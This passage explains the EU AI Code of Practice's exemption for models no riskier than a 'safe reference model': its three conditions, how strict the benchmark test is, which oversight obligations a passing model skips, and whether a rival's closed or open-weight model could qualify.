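- The developer making the comparison has "sufficient visibility" into its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, and into the tools and resources it can use.
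- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions. Its developer must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen. The model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, although the developer can disregard minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. Finally, the developer must not know of any difference, such as in safeguards or tool access, that could foreseeably raise the risk materially.

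The benchmark condition is stricter than it may look. Suppose that two models are identical and a developer compares them on ten benchmarks with independent random errors. If each model is equally likely to score higher on any one benchmark, the new model will score no higher on all ten only

0.5^10 ≈ 0.1%

of the time. With a margin wide enough that chance alone exceeds it on only 5% of benchmarks, the new model will pass all ten about 60% of the time. A great deal therefore depends on what counts as negligible. The Code also requires a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement errors and missing information about the reference model, so uncertainty should make the exemption harder to get.

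A model that passes still needs safeguards, tests by its own developer and a report to the AI Office, which must explain why both models meet the conditions. But the developer no longer has to:

- have independent outsiders test the model for that risk before release
- give outside evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards
- update its report every six months, if the model passes for every risk the developer has identified
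- publish a summary of the report.

If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or carry out everything it skipped.

The Code doesn't restrict reference models to a developer's own, so a rival's closed model could qualify, but this would be very difficult in practice. The Code assumes that a company has sufficient visibility into its own models, and into others only if it has all the information it would need for a full risk assessment, including the weights. Without all of that information, the company would have to show that what it knew was sufficient. OpenAI could hardly learn that much about Mythos 5.1 from a system card and a paid account, and Anthropic would have little reason to share the rest. Two companies with a close partnership might share enough information.

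A rival's open-weight model is a more plausible reference because anyone can inspect the weights. But the weights don't reveal everything about the model's training or its developer's safeguards, and the model would still have to meet the other two conditions. If people could easily remove its refusals and use it for serious attacks, there would be good reason to doubt that its risks were acceptable.

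The rule is intended for a much simpler case, in which a company releases several related models together, according to a speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI. If Anthropic showed that its large Opus model was safe and applied similar safeguards to the smaller Sonnet and Haiku, it would have little extra work on those two. That is a sensible way to avoid repeating expensive tests, provided the smaller models are no more capable than Opus in any dangerous field.

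The Code separately exempts a developer from its requirements for protecting a model against theft if the model is less capable than at least one that anyone can download, including another company's. A thief would then gain little from stealing it. Williams and colleagues think it is less clear whether EU rules let a company use competitors as a baseline for its other safeguards.

There is no known public example of a developer using a rival's model as its safe reference model. The European Commission could enforce the underlying rules only from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Even if a developer has used the test, the public might not find out, because the developer submits its justification to the AI Office and doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that passes.
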